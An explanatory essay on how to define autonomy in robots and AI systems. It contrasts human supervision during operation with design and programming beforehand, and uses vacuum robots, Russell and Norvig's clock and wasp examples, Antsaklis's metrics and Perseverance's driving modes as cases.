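# Human Supervision Before and During Operation as a Test of Autonomy in Robots and AI Systems

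## Two kinds of human supervision and two criteria of autonomy

In robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), an autonomous machine is, roughly, one that does its work without a person steering it. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and outside engineering it mostly describes people or states that govern themselves. It is difficult to apply to machines because people can steer them at two different times. They can drive, correct or stop a machine while it works, and they can design, program, train and instruct it before it starts. A machine that nobody touches while it works may therefore still do exactly what its makers arranged.

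The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner presses a button and leaves for the day. The vacuum turns at the table legs and returns to its dock, and no person touches it or sends it a signal until evening. Described this way, it is about as autonomous as a household machine gets. But engineers chose cleaning as its job, wrote the rule that makes it turn when its bumper meets a table leg, and set the battery level at which it heads for the dock, so it can also be described as spending the day carrying out other people's decisions. Both descriptions are true, and no further fact about the vacuum would settle which of them bears on its autonomy.

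A run is the period of operation over which someone judges a machine's autonomy. Pre-behavioural supervision is everything people settle about the machine's behaviour before the run: design, code, training, goals and instructions. ("Pre-behavioural" is a descriptive label, not an established term.) On-line supervision is human monitoring of the machine during the run, with the power to intervene. An on-line intervention is a human input during the run that changes what the machine does.

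Whether a human action counts as preparation or intervention can depend on where the run begins and ends. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) describes a person who carries a robot vacuum from room to room and sets it down in each, where it cleans unaided. If the run is the cleaning of one room, the carrying is part of the preparation and nobody intervenes, but if the run is the cleaning of the house, each trip between rooms is an intervention, even though the person and the machine do the same things in both cases.

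Under the on-line criterion, a machine is autonomous to the extent that it operates without human intervention during the run, however people prepared it. The design-independence criterion also requires that the designer's prior decisions not fix the machine's behaviour. A machine that people steer throughout the run fails both criteria, so the dispute is about machines that people leave alone once the run has begun.

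### What a designer can fix in advance

Much of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of the phrase "fixing the behaviour". A designer can fix a machine's movements, its rules for acting on what it senses, its goal, or its learning procedure, and fixing one of these can leave another open.

The simplest case is a machine whose movements are fixed in advance. *Autonomy and Control in Animals and Robots* (Bekey, 2005) describes early industrial arms as preprogrammed for specific tasks, with no ability to sense or reason. Such a welding arm would make the same movements whether or not a car door was in front of it.

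The vacuum's makers, by contrast, fixed rules that map percepts to actions. A percept is what an agent's sensors deliver to it at a given moment. When the bumper is pressed, for example, the vacuum backs up and turns. The makers did not fix its path, which depends on furniture they have never seen.

A designer can also fix a goal and leave the machine to compute the steps. The goal need not be stated explicitly in the machine. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth give the example of a thermostat, which has a built-in preference for a pleasant room temperature but arguably does not know it. They add that an agent's preferences are often its designer's, but an agent can sometimes acquire goals while running.

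A designer who gives a system a learning procedure fixes how its rules change with experience, but not which rules result. The philosopher Margaret Boden thought this mattered to autonomy. As Wheeler explains her view in *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, two agents with identical mechanisms at "birth" may respond differently to the same thing after different histories, so each has a kind of individuality. Pfeifer and Scheier reach a similar conclusion by considering control in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their textbook *Understanding Intelligence*. They argue that one agent can control another only as far as it knows the other's internal state. A designer knows less about the internal state of a robot that has learned things on its own, and so can control it less. On their view, autonomy is relative to a particular person, and a robot has more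 of it the less that person knows about its internal state.

A little notation shows how much the designer leaves open. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ be successive percepts and a₁, a₂, a₃ the machine's actions. A designer who fixes the movements writes down the list of actions, which doesn't depend on the percepts. A designer who fixes the rules writes down a function f, with aₜ = f(pₜ), so the actions vary with the surroundings. A designer who fixes a learning procedure L supplies a starting rule f₁ and a way of revising it, fₜ₊₁ = L(fₜ, pₜ), and the machine acts by its current rule, aₜ = fₜ(pₜ). If nothing in L is random, then f₁ and L together settle what the machine would do after every possible series of percepts. So the learning machine also follows a fixed rule, but a far longer one that takes its whole history as input. The designer doesn't know which history the machine will have, and in practice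 couldn't work out what it would do after most of them. The two camps disagree about, among other things, whether that ignorance is enough for independence.

### What a person can do during the run

A person near a running machine can watch it, stand ready to act, or intervene. Watching alone does not affect the machine, so it is not supervision in the sense defined above. A neighbour who sees the vacuum through the window, for example, has no way to stop it. The International Committee of the Red Cross applies the same requirement to weapons in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, which says that a human supervisor needs a communication link or physical controls to take back control or switch the system off.

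Engineers distinguish between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop." As *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses the terms, a human in the loop influences most or all of a system's decisions throughout its operation, while a human on the loop supervises a system that can usually carry on without intervention. A supervisor on the loop may therefore stand ready for a whole run without needing to intervene.

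If we count only interventions, the machine is autonomous during such a run. Some definitions are stricter. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) measures autonomy by how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and counts light supervision as involvement. This view has some merit, because a supervisor who could have stopped the machine but chose not to partly determined that it would continue. How much she determined depends on how well she supervised, since an operator who would not have noticed when to intervene had little control over the machine. The Red Cross report lists automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) and poor awareness of the situation among the weaknesses of on-the-loop control.

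The table crosses the two kinds of supervision, with "much" and "little" as rough amounts.

| | Much on-line supervision | Little on-line supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Much pre-behavioural supervision** | A drone on a programmed route, with a pilot who keeps correcting it | A toaster that heats for a preset time |
| **Little pre-behavioural supervision** | A toy car that a child drives by remote control | A robot that learns, alone, to find its way round a building its makers never saw |

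The drone and the toy car are not autonomous by either criterion. The learning robot does well on both, though it still had some human supervision beforehand, since somebody built it and chose how it learns. The two criteria give different results for the toaster, because nobody intervenes while it heats but its maker decided in advance everything it does. The vacuum also belongs in the right-hand column, somewhere between the toaster and the learning robot, because its maker fixed its rules but not the path it takes.

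Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz (2021) describe a common contrast between automation and autonomy. An automated machine carries out fixed patterns of action without human intervention, whether or not they have the desired effect, while an autonomous system takes account of changes in its surroundings. In their example, an automated toaster heats every kind of bread for the same time, however easily it burns, and a more autonomous one would sense how brown the bread is. This criterion requires little independence, because the more autonomous toaster still follows a rule its maker wrote to reach a result its maker chose, and only the heating time varies.

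### How the definitions divide

Poole and Mackworth's definition does not include this requirement. They define an autonomous agent as one that acts in the world without human intervention, and a semi-autonomous agent as one that acts with a human in the loop, who may supply perceptual information or carry out the task. They also discuss the agent's preferences, but their definition does not depend on who chose them.

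Bekey similarly defines autonomous systems as those that can operate in the real world without any form of external control for extended periods. He allows that they may do what their creator intended or something unexpected. But his usage doesn't always fit this definition. After describing preprogrammed industrial arms, he writes that manufacturers now fit such robots with cameras, other sensors and on-board processors "to allow for some autonomy". This suggests that the old arms had little or none, even though nobody steered them while they welded, so the absence of an operator was not enough. Perhaps he would say that they worked only in highly structured surroundings, which he treats as a limit on autonomy elsewhere in the chapter.

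Other definitions include more conditions. In *Autonomy*, a review of how artificial life researchers use the term, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) quote Pfeifer's 1996 design principle that autonomous agents must be able to function "without human intervention, supervision, or instruction". How strict this requirement is depends on the meaning of "instruction". If it means telling the machine what to do during the run, Pfeifer has only spelled out the on-line criterion more fully. If it also includes a program written beforehand, hardly any robot qualifies. Froese and colleagues seem to take it the first way, since they remark that many artificial agents meet the requirement almost trivially.

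Froese and colleagues object mainly to the broader usage, in which a robot is autonomous if it can deal with its environment without ongoing human intervention, because it admits agents whose behaviour someone has completely pre-specified. They support this objection with Nolfi and Floreano's book on evolutionary robotics (2000), which does not call an agent autonomous if its conduct is "largely dictated by the experimenter". They also cite a passage some eighty pages earlier in the same book as an example of the broad usage, so the two criteria can evidently coexist in one text.

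*An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) defines autonomy as the extent to which a robot can operate without external intervention in the tasks "it was designed for (or that it creates for itself)". Under this definition, a robot is no less autonomous for doing exactly the job its makers gave it. Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, by contrast, ties autonomy to learning.

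### Counting what researchers mean

Quotations show a disagreement, but not how common each side is. Kim and colleagues have the best evidence on that, at least for the field of human-robot interaction. They searched two conferences and two journals, up to July 2023, for every item with a word beginning "auton-" in its title, abstract or keywords. Removing 262 short items, such as extended abstracts and videos, left 500 full papers. Four researchers read 40 of these together until they agreed on the categories, and then one researcher read each of the other 460, asking for help with the ambiguous ones.

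Kim and colleagues found a definition of the word in 235 papers, fewer than half the total. The definition was explicit in 98 and implied in 137. Another 238 papers used "autonomous" only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle", and the rest mentioned it only in summaries of earlier work or were about human autonomy. The researchers then sorted the 235 papers by the form of autonomy each referred to, and a paper could fall under several forms.

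Most of the papers, 178 or about 76%, dealt with what Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy, the degree to which human operators are uninvolved at runtime. This definition is almost identical in wording to the on-line criterion. Their example of a robot with full operational autonomy is a Roomba cleaning its assigned area. At the other end is a robot that a hidden experimenter controls, a common set-up in the field.

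Only 18 papers, under 8%, considered what Kim and colleagues call non-deterministic autonomy, the degree to which a robot's behaviour is not specified before runtime. The term has nothing to do with randomness. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with a robot travelling to a destination. In one version, the designer specifies the route: forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre. In the other, the designer specifies only the destination, and the robot works out a path at runtime. The second robot has more autonomy of this kind, even though its behaviour may be just as predictable. One paper they quote requires both forms of autonomy. Its robot's behaviour is neither remote-controlled nor scripted, but comes from an algorithm that reacts to the sensors.

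The lopsided count is good evidence that the on-line criterion is the default in this field. I would not rely on the exact proportions, because a single reader classified most of the papers and the team developed the categories as they went along. Kim and colleagues also assume that the 238 papers with a bare label used it in the operational sense, if any, which is plausible for a phrase like "autonomous vehicle" but unconfirmed. The count also measures only usage. Researchers in this field have good reason to care who is controlling the robot, and little reason to ask who wrote its code, because their experiments so often compare a robot that runs by itself with one that a person secretly controls.

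Convenience may also play a part, since operational autonomy is fairly easy to measure. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment that varied how long the operator could neglect the robot, with a longer time counting as more autonomy. They admit that how to measure non-deterministic autonomy "remains unclear." They consider counting the "if" statements in the code, the variety of environments in which the robot might run, or the sophistication of the processes that select its actions. None of these satisfies them, because the robot's programming would still determine what it does in a given context. The learning procedure discussed above has the same problem, because a fixed rule one level further back still determines whatever the designer seems to leave open. Kim and colleagues keep the concept anyway because they think it captures a difference between robots that are equally free of operators.

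### Choosing the route and choosing the goal

The robot that plans its own path has a high degree of non-deterministic autonomy but does not choose its destination, so many philosophers would deny that it is autonomous. Pim Haselager described this contrast in a 2005 paper, "Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy". He suggested that robotics had developed a technical sense of the word, which concerns performing tasks independently, while the philosophical sense concerns the capacity to choose one's own goals. He argued that philosophers and roboticists cannot straightforwardly debate whether a robot is autonomous because they mean such different things by the word.

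The Institutional Robotics blog post *Autonomy* (2007) reports Haselager's working definition of the technical sense, in which agents handle unpredictable events "without recourse to an outside designer, operator or controller". The mention of a designer is at most a small step toward design-independence, because a robot that never has to go back to its designer for help may still have got all its goals from that designer. The philosophical complaint, as the post reports it, is that programmers and designers are the only source of a robot's goals. The post adds that roboticists can safely ignore this complaint, and that philosophers who think free choice is an illusion in people too do ignore it. Haselager went on to propose a third sense, in which a goal can belong to a robot because of the robot's body.

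More recent writers make the same distinction under other names. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the two kinds "weak" and "strong" autonomy. Weak autonomy is the ability to choose the means to goals that someone else has supplied. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that autonomy in the engineering sense has no bearing on whether a robot is morally responsible for what it does, because responsibility usually requires something like the capacity to choose one's goals and act freely.

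The design-independence criterion varies in strictness with what the designer must leave open. Kim and colleagues' version requires only that the route to the goal be left open, while the philosophical sense requires the goal itself to be open. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) set a stricter criterion in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*. They argue that if a designer fully specifies what a system is, and the system cannot rebuild itself by its own activity, then it can only follow the laws in its design. Its goals remain the designer's even if it learns, because its ability to change with experience is limited at some level, and the designer set that limit too.

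An obvious objection is that nothing anyone has built would pass. Di Paolo and Iizuka accept this about the robots of their day, but hold that living things pass because an organism continually produces and maintains itself. An organism also has limits, but they come partly from its own activity. Di Paolo and Iizuka don't consider artificial autonomy a contradiction in terms, but they think the designer has to stop specifying the machine and instead set up conditions in which a system can form and sustain itself.

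## A clock set in advance and a wasp that cannot learn

The most widely read version of the design-independence criterion is probably in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. For a machine to count as autonomous, its behaviour has to depend on what it finds out rather than on what its designer already knew. This is much milder than Di Paolo and Iizuka's version, since the machine doesn't have to build or maintain itself.

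In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) treat an ordinary clock as a very simple agent with no percepts. Its hands move in the same way whatever happens around it. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the right thing for the clock to do is to turn itself back six hours, but nobody is upset when it fails to, because it cannot detect the trip. Russell and Norvig then imagine a manufacturer who knows the date of the trip and builds in a mechanism that adjusts the hands at the right moment. This clock shows the correct time after the flight, but they write that "the intelligence seems to belong to the clock's designer". They conclude that an agent lacks autonomy if it acts entirely on built-in knowledge and need not attend to its percepts.

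The example is a strong one because nothing goes wrong in it. The clock does what it should and nobody touches it during the trip, so it passes the on-line criterion. Anyone who still hesitates to call it autonomous can't be objecting to failure or to interference, and the remaining ground for objection is that somebody else worked out the answer beforehand. A clock that picked up a local time signal on arrival would show the same time and seem to deserve more of the credit. (In a footnote, Russell and Norvig mention that one of them gets a small thrill when his computer resets itself for daylight saving time. If the computer does this from a stored list of dates, it is in the same position as the clock.)

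A sceptic could reply that the example is about credit for intelligence, which is different from self-government. A dull person who makes all her own decisions still governs herself, and being clever may not be enough for someone who follows orders. Russell and Norvig move from credit for intelligence to self-government without comment.

In 1995 they defined a system as autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". In another footnote they acknowledged a looser usage, for any machine "not under the immediate control of a human", and said their own sense was stronger. So they knew the on-line criterion, which Poole and Mackworth take as their whole definition, and thought it was too weak.

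Later editions drop the clock from this passage and define the lack of autonomy instead. In an intermediate edition of *Intelligent Agents*, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts. The fourth and latest edition changes "its own percepts" to "its own percepts and learning processes". Both versions make autonomy a matter of degree, but teachers sometimes turn it into a strict rule. In *Intelligent Agents*, a set of slides for a university course based on the book, the lecturer writes that a system isn't autonomous if its designer guides it by "a priori decisions". The lecturer adds that an autonomous agent can always say "no", though Russell and Norvig's definition doesn't require this.

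Russell and Norvig's sense of the word may not be the stronger one, since a stronger sense would have to exclude every machine under immediate human control. The fourth edition counts keyboard, mouse and voice input among a software agent's percepts, and by the same reasoning the radio signals that steer a toy car are the car's percepts. The toy has hardly any built-in knowledge and its movements depend almost entirely on those signals, so the definition, read literally, makes it highly autonomous. Russell and Norvig can't have wanted that result. To avoid it, they need the on-line criterion as a further condition, which the footnote suggests they took for granted.

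### The beetle and the wasp

The other two examples are insects. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there, and the behaviour fails when that assumption is false.

Later editions add the female sphex, a digger wasp, which Russell and Norvig call slightly more intelligent. She stings a caterpillar, drags it to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. She will repeat this dozens of times. Russell and Norvig conclude that she cannot learn that her innate plan is failing.

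Real wasps do not always keep repeating the check. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times without any change in her behaviour. Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. Writers who repeated the story usually left this out. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp of another species on several days. She stopped making the extra check after four removals on each of the first two days and after seven on the last.

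In the largest test that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of each of 31 wasps up to fifteen times. Twelve wasps checked the burrow again every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons. The repetition may also be less stupid than it looks, because Walter Teschner found that some digger wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so that they can come out head first and seize the prey.

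In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) also found both fixed and flexible responses. They offered paralysed caterpillars to heath sand-wasps, another kind of digger wasp, before and after each phase of nesting. Whether a wasp accepted the prey depended strongly on what she had found when she inspected her brood.

These observations show how hard the definition is to apply from the outside, though they don't refute it, since it requires only that a wasp like the one in the story be possible. A wasp that breaks the loop at the fifth attempt may have learned that her plan was failing, or she may have inherited a plan that includes giving up after a few attempts. The Peckhams' wasp got no quicker from one day to the next, which counts a little against learning. The sand-wasps plainly use their percepts, but they could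 do so by an inborn rule such as "bring food if the larva is healthy", without learning. Following such a rule would be a gain in autonomy under the intermediate edition's wording. Whether it would be one under the fourth edition's is less clear, because the wasp would have percepts but no learning process.

The clock succeeds, whereas the beetle and the storybook wasp fail because they cannot change course when the world changes. No person designed or instructed either insect, so the clock is the only one of the three examples in which the trouble, if there is any, comes from a designer.

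### Scripts in a two-square world

Russell and Norvig's vacuum world is small enough that we can check such claims by counting. It has two squares, A on the left and B on the right, each either clean or dirty. The agent starts in one of them, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible starting states. The agent perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. Its actions are Left, Right and Suck. Suck cleans the current square, and a move that would take the agent out of the world leaves it where it is.

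Suppose a designer writes a blind script, a fixed list of actions that uses no percepts: Suck, Right, Suck. If the agent starts in A, it cleans A, moves to B and cleans B, so it succeeds from all four states in which it starts in A. If it starts in B, Right has no effect and it never reaches A, so it succeeds only from the two states in which A is already clean. The script therefore succeeds from 6 of the 8 possible starting states.

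A longer script (Suck, Right, Suck, Left, Suck) cleans both squares from all 8 states. The first Suck is unnecessary because moving Right leaves the agent in B wherever it began, so Right, Suck, Left, Suck also works from every state. The designer has removed the uncertainty about the agent's position without giving the agent any way to perceive where it is.

The alternative is a simple reflex agent, Russell and Norvig's term for an agent that acts only on its current percept. Its rule is to suck if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. It also succeeds from all 8 states, in at most three actions. So far, using percepts has saved a step or two.

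The difference becomes large if dirt can return, a variation that Russell and Norvig also consider. They award one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. Suppose both squares are clean and new dirt falls on A just after step 100. The scripted agent finished its five actions long ago and sits still, so it loses a point at each of the 900 remaining steps. The reflex agent is still moving between the squares. It sucks up the dirt at once if it is in A, and otherwise moves there first, so it loses at most one point. No human intervenes in either run, so the two machines get the same verdict under the on-line criterion.

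This result supports Russell and Norvig less than it seems to, because a designer who expects dirt to return can write a better script that repeats Right, Suck, Left, Suck forever. Like the other scripts, it senses nothing, yet it loses at most three points after the new dirt falls. If each move also lost a point, as in another of Russell and Norvig's variations, this script would outscore the reflex agent over a long spell with a clean floor, because it moves only every second step.

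| Machine | Starting states from which it cleans both squares | Deals with returning dirt | Uses percepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suck, Right, Suck | 6 of 8 | No | No |
| Suck, Right, Suck, Left, Suck | 8 of 8 | No | No |
| Right, Suck, Left, Suck, repeated | 8 of 8 | Yes | No |
| Simple reflex agent | 8 of 8 | Yes | Yes |

The short scripts fail because their designer did not foresee enough, and more foresight would fix them. Like the clock set for Australia, the repeating script does well but has no autonomy by Russell and Norvig's definition. It does well only because the designer knew the layout of a tiny world. In a building with an unknown floor plan, no script of reasonable length would work, and a machine would have to explore.

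### Goals and uncertainties without a designer

If the problem with scripts is that they break when something unexpected happens, autonomy could be defined by how a system handles uncertainty, without reference to its designer. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) gives such a definition from control engineering. Let G be a set of goals and U a set of uncertainties in the system and its environment. The system is autonomous with respect to G under U if it can achieve all the goals in G despite all the uncertainties in U, without external intervention. Antsaklis compares "autonomous" to "optimal", which means little unless we know what is being optimised and under which constraints.

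He argues that without uncertainties, engineers could program a system in advance to reach any goal its structure and environment allowed. Autonomy is valuable because they never know enough to do that. An airport train on fixed rails faces few uncertainties, mostly in the flow of passengers at each station, while a car in a city must cope with pedestrians, weather and other drivers.

The definition gives graded answers in the vacuum world. Suppose the goal is to clean both squares once, and the uncertainty is which of the 8 states the agent starts in. The five-action script is autonomous with respect to that goal under that uncertainty, but Suck, Right, Suck is not. Antsaklis also proposes a level of autonomy, L = M_G × M_U, where M_G measures the goals a system achieves and M_U measures the uncertainties under which it achieves them. If we hold the goal constant and simply count starting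 states, the short script has three quarters of the longer one's level. This count is crude, since Antsaklis wants M_U to reflect the size and frequency of the uncertainties as well as their number. If we require the floor to stay clean and add returning dirt to the uncertainties, neither finite script is autonomous, but the repeating script and the reflex agent still are.

Unlike Russell and Norvig, Antsaklis would not separate those two. He deliberately leaves the means, including sensing and feedback, out of his definition of autonomy because he thinks they bear on whether a system is smart or intelligent. Under his definition, a machine without sensors can be as autonomous as one with them, provided that it copes with as much.

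His definition does explain most of what is wrong with the clock. The clock's goal is to show local time, and the uncertainty is where its owner will go and when. It works for only one itinerary, so if the owner delays the flight by a day, it is wrong for a day. Its U is therefore very small. This explanation does not depend on who built the clock or what they knew.

Suppose, though, that the maker foresaw every trip the owner would ever take and built in all the changes. Whether this clock is autonomous depends on what U contains. Antsaklis explains uncertainty by what "we" would need to know in order to program the system in advance, which suggests that U contains whatever the designer doesn't know. The definition then depends on the designer again. If U instead contains every trip the owner might have taken, the definition doesn't depend on the designer, and the clock still fails because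 it can handle only the trips the owner actually takes. But a clock with a built-in response to every possible trip would pass, and Russell and Norvig would say that it, too, relied on its maker's knowledge. Antsaklis's definition captures the fragility of pre-programmed machines but doesn't address where a machine's responses came from.

Antsaklis's second definition, which he presents as equivalent to the first, also supports the on-line criterion. It replaces uncertainties with the outside interventions that a system needs in order to reach its goals, so the level becomes L = M_G / M_I, where M_I measures those interventions. A simple thermostat needs someone to change its setting when the household goes out or goes to bed, and a smart one with occupancy sensors needs less of this. When dirt returns, nobody restarts the five-action script, so it receives no interventions, but it needs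 a restart to reach its goal and the reflex agent doesn't. An on-line criterion that counts needed interventions rather than actual ones can therefore distinguish the two. It also avoids calling an idle vacuum on a dirty floor autonomous just because nobody has helped it.

Antsaklis derives the equivalence by setting M_I × M_U equal to 1, on the ground that a system that needs less help must be coping with more. But the equation fails for a system that needs no help at all, because M_I is then 0 and no finite value of M_U makes the product 1. The equation is best read as meaning only that one quantity rises as the other falls.

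### Learning by a rule that someone else wrote

Russell and Norvig still improve on Antsaklis by considering where a machine's answers come from. But they have to show that a machine can have answers of its own, and each of their candidates depends heavily on its designer.

The reflex agent detects whether the square is dirty, but its rule comes from the designer, who knew that sucking removes dirt and that the other square is the place to look next. There are only four possible percepts (two squares, each clean or dirty), so the whole program fits in a table with four rows. This is awkward because the first edition also discusses an agent that looks up each action in a table indexed by everything it has perceived, and Russell and Norvig say that agent has no autonomy because the calculation of its best actions is "entirely built-in". The table-driven agent uses its percepts to choose every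 action. If it still has no autonomy, the reflex agent shouldn't have any either, since it could run from such a table.

Learning is the obvious way for an agent to rely less on its designer, and the fourth edition's added words point to it. Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum that learns to predict where and when dirt will appear. But the designer also supplies much of a learning agent. In the fourth edition, such an agent has a part that chooses actions, a part that revises how it chooses them, a part that suggests exploratory actions, and a critic that scores the results against a performance standard. The standard must be fixed, and Russell and Norvig recommend thinking of it as outside the agent, because the agent must not alter it to suit its own behaviour. The performance measure exists first in the mind of the designer or the users. Their learning taxi may discover that shaken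 passengers leave no tips, but the fixed standard determines that tips count in its favour.

More learning does not loosen this tie either. Russell and Norvig expect that, after enough experience, an agent's behaviour can become "effectively independent" of its prior knowledge. If two vacuums with different built-in beliefs about where dirt collects learn well in the same house under the same scoring rule, their beliefs converge, and both end up doing what the rule rewards in that house. Learning has corrected their designers' mistakes about the dirt, so they serve their designers' purpose better than before. Russell and Norvig recommend autonomy for this reason, arguing that a rational agent should learn to make up for prior knowledge that is partial or wrong. Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, also allows that a robot may adapt or replan when it meets events that nobody modelled,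 but insists that all cognitive agents have limits.

Removing the designer's contribution entirely doesn't make an agent autonomous. Russell and Norvig say that an agent with little or no experience would have to act randomly unless the designer gave some assistance, which they compare to the reflexes that keep a young animal alive until it can learn. A vacuum that acts at random doesn't rely on anyone's knowledge, but its own experience doesn't determine its behaviour either, so it would be odd to call it highly autonomous. Less reliance on the designer therefore doesn't always mean more autonomy, although the later wording of the definition implies that it does.

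The best defence of Russell and Norvig rests on the word "knowledge". A designer who writes a learning rule doesn't thereby know what the machine will learn. The clock's maker knew about Australia, but the learning vacuum's maker didn't know that crumbs collect under one particular table on Sunday afternoons. The vacuum learned that in operation. This also helps explain the harsh verdict on the table-driven agent. A lookup table for chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries by Russell and Norvig's estimate, and a designer who filled them all in correctly would have to know the right reply to every position, leaving the agent nothing to discover. A learner and a table could behave identically in every possible circumstance and still differ in how much of that behaviour their designers knew in advance.

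On that reading, the definition measures how much of the information behind its behaviour a machine gathered for itself. This is a real property, and the clock shows that a machine can succeed without it. But in most of Russell and Norvig's examples, the property matters because a machine that gathers information can cope when its designer was wrong, an ability usually called adaptability. They make the same connection when they defend autonomy as sound engineering and expect a truly autonomous agent to succeed in a wide variety of environments, "given sufficient time to adapt". The definition gives a good reason to prefer the learning vacuum to the script, but the designer still decides what counts as a clean floor.

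## Mars rovers, which cannot be steered while they drive

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, follows a script on some drives, taking a path that people laid out on Earth, and uses its percepts on others to find its own way to a goal. Nobody steers it while it drives, because Mars is too far away. The distance between the planets varies from about 55 million to about 400 million kilometres, so a radio signal takes between roughly 3 and 22 minutes to cross it. At the average distance that NASA gives, 225 million kilometres, the signal takes 12.5 minutes. A driver on Earth would see a rock 12.5 minutes after the rover's camera did, and a steering correction would take another 12.5 minutes to arrive. Perseverance covers about 93 metres an hour when it navigates for itself, so it would travel nearly 39 metres in those 25 minutes.

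People therefore plan the rover's route in advance. The rover sends back images and data about its condition. "Drivers" at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built and runs the rover, study the terrain and plot a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They send the commands through NASA's Deep Space Network of radio antennas, and see the results only after the rover has carried them out. Engineers plan each day meticulously, but once the rover starts driving, "it's on its own", according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).

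The communication delay prevents engineers from steering the rover continuously, but in principle they could correct its route every hour or so. The rover's record drive lasted about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), which is long enough for several messages to go back and forth. Engineers don't make these occasional corrections because the planning cycle doesn't provide for them.

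The European Space Agency (ESA) calls the two extremes of robot control off-line programming and teleoperation. In off-line programming, as ESA's *Robot-User Interfacing* defines it, people put everything they want a robot to do into a program, which the robot then executes. In teleoperation, a person drives the robot through its task. ESA considers off-line programming suitable for repeated work in a familiar, unchanging environment, and teleoperation for unpredictable environments that need continuous human judgement. Mars is unpredictable, but teleoperation is impossible there, so engineers can either write cautious programs for ground they have already seen or give the rover some means of coping with ground they haven't.

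### Two drives by one rover

In early October 2024, on sol 1288 of its mission (a sol is a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day), Perseverance drove 93 metres in "unguarded" mode while climbing Summerland Trail, a slope on the way out of Jezero Crater. In this mode the rover follows the path sent from Earth, whatever its cameras show of the terrain (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Roving on the Edge*). The planners had expected an easy climb because the ground looked like places rovers had crossed before, but it was so loose that many drives ended early.

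On over 99% of its driving, Perseverance has compared successive images to measure how far it has actually moved, and it stops if its wheels slip beyond a limit that people have set. Even an unguarded drive is therefore not quite a blind script like the ones in the two-square vacuum world. In this mode, the rover can abandon the planners' path but can't choose another.

On its record drive, on 19 June 2025 (sol 1540), Perseverance covered 411.7 metres and steered itself for 403 of them, using navigation software that its engineers call ENav and NASA usually calls AutoNav. According to *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020), ENav builds a height map of the ground from stereo images, ranks the possible manoeuvres, checks them for safety and selects the best one for reaching the goal. In the simulations reported in *MLNav* (2022), ENav considered 14 turns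 on the spot, each followed by one of 11 three-metre arcs and then by one of 11 more. These combine into 1,694 possible paths (14 × 11 × 11), reaching about 6 metres ahead, and ENav compares them again at each step.

People still had a large part in the drive. They chose the goal, and in this mode the rover also avoids "keep-out zones" that planners mark on its map beforehand. The team scheduled the drive to start as soon as the motors were warm, and used the tilt of the ground to work out how late the rover could continue before the Sun shone into its cameras. The drive with the most self-steering may well have needed more preparation than a short drive along a fixed path, so the amount of preparation does not reliably show how much of the rover's behaviour people set in advance.

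Neither drive included an on-line intervention, so the on-line criterion does not distinguish them. In *Automation and Autonomy*, the slides for a chapter of her robotics textbook, Murphy (2019) distinguishes automation, which executes a plan, perhaps always the same one, from autonomy, which keeps generating new plans. By this test, the unguarded drive was automation and nearly all of the record drive was autonomy. Murphy's example of autonomy is a robot that explores Mars and makes decisions in real time instead of waiting for people on Earth, but this fits Perseverance only when ENav is choosing the path.

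Murphy adds that "autonomous" refers to a capability and doesn't mean that a robot can do the entire job. ESA's *Control, Autonomy and Intelligence* lists directives that range from "drive to x,y" to a request to analyse any strange stone nearby, which shows how much more of the job a rover could do. On sol 1540, Perseverance planned its route to a destination that people had chosen.

### Three quarters or nine tenths

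Perseverance had driven about 42.3 kilometres by 11 December 2025, and Maimone and colleagues give the distance it drove in each mode.

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Finds a path round obstacles and keep-out zones | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Checks the terrain and stops if there is an obstacle in its path | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.4% |

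By this count, the rover chose its own path for about three quarters of the distance. But the same paper gives the autonomous share as over 90%, and JPL also uses that figure in its publicity.

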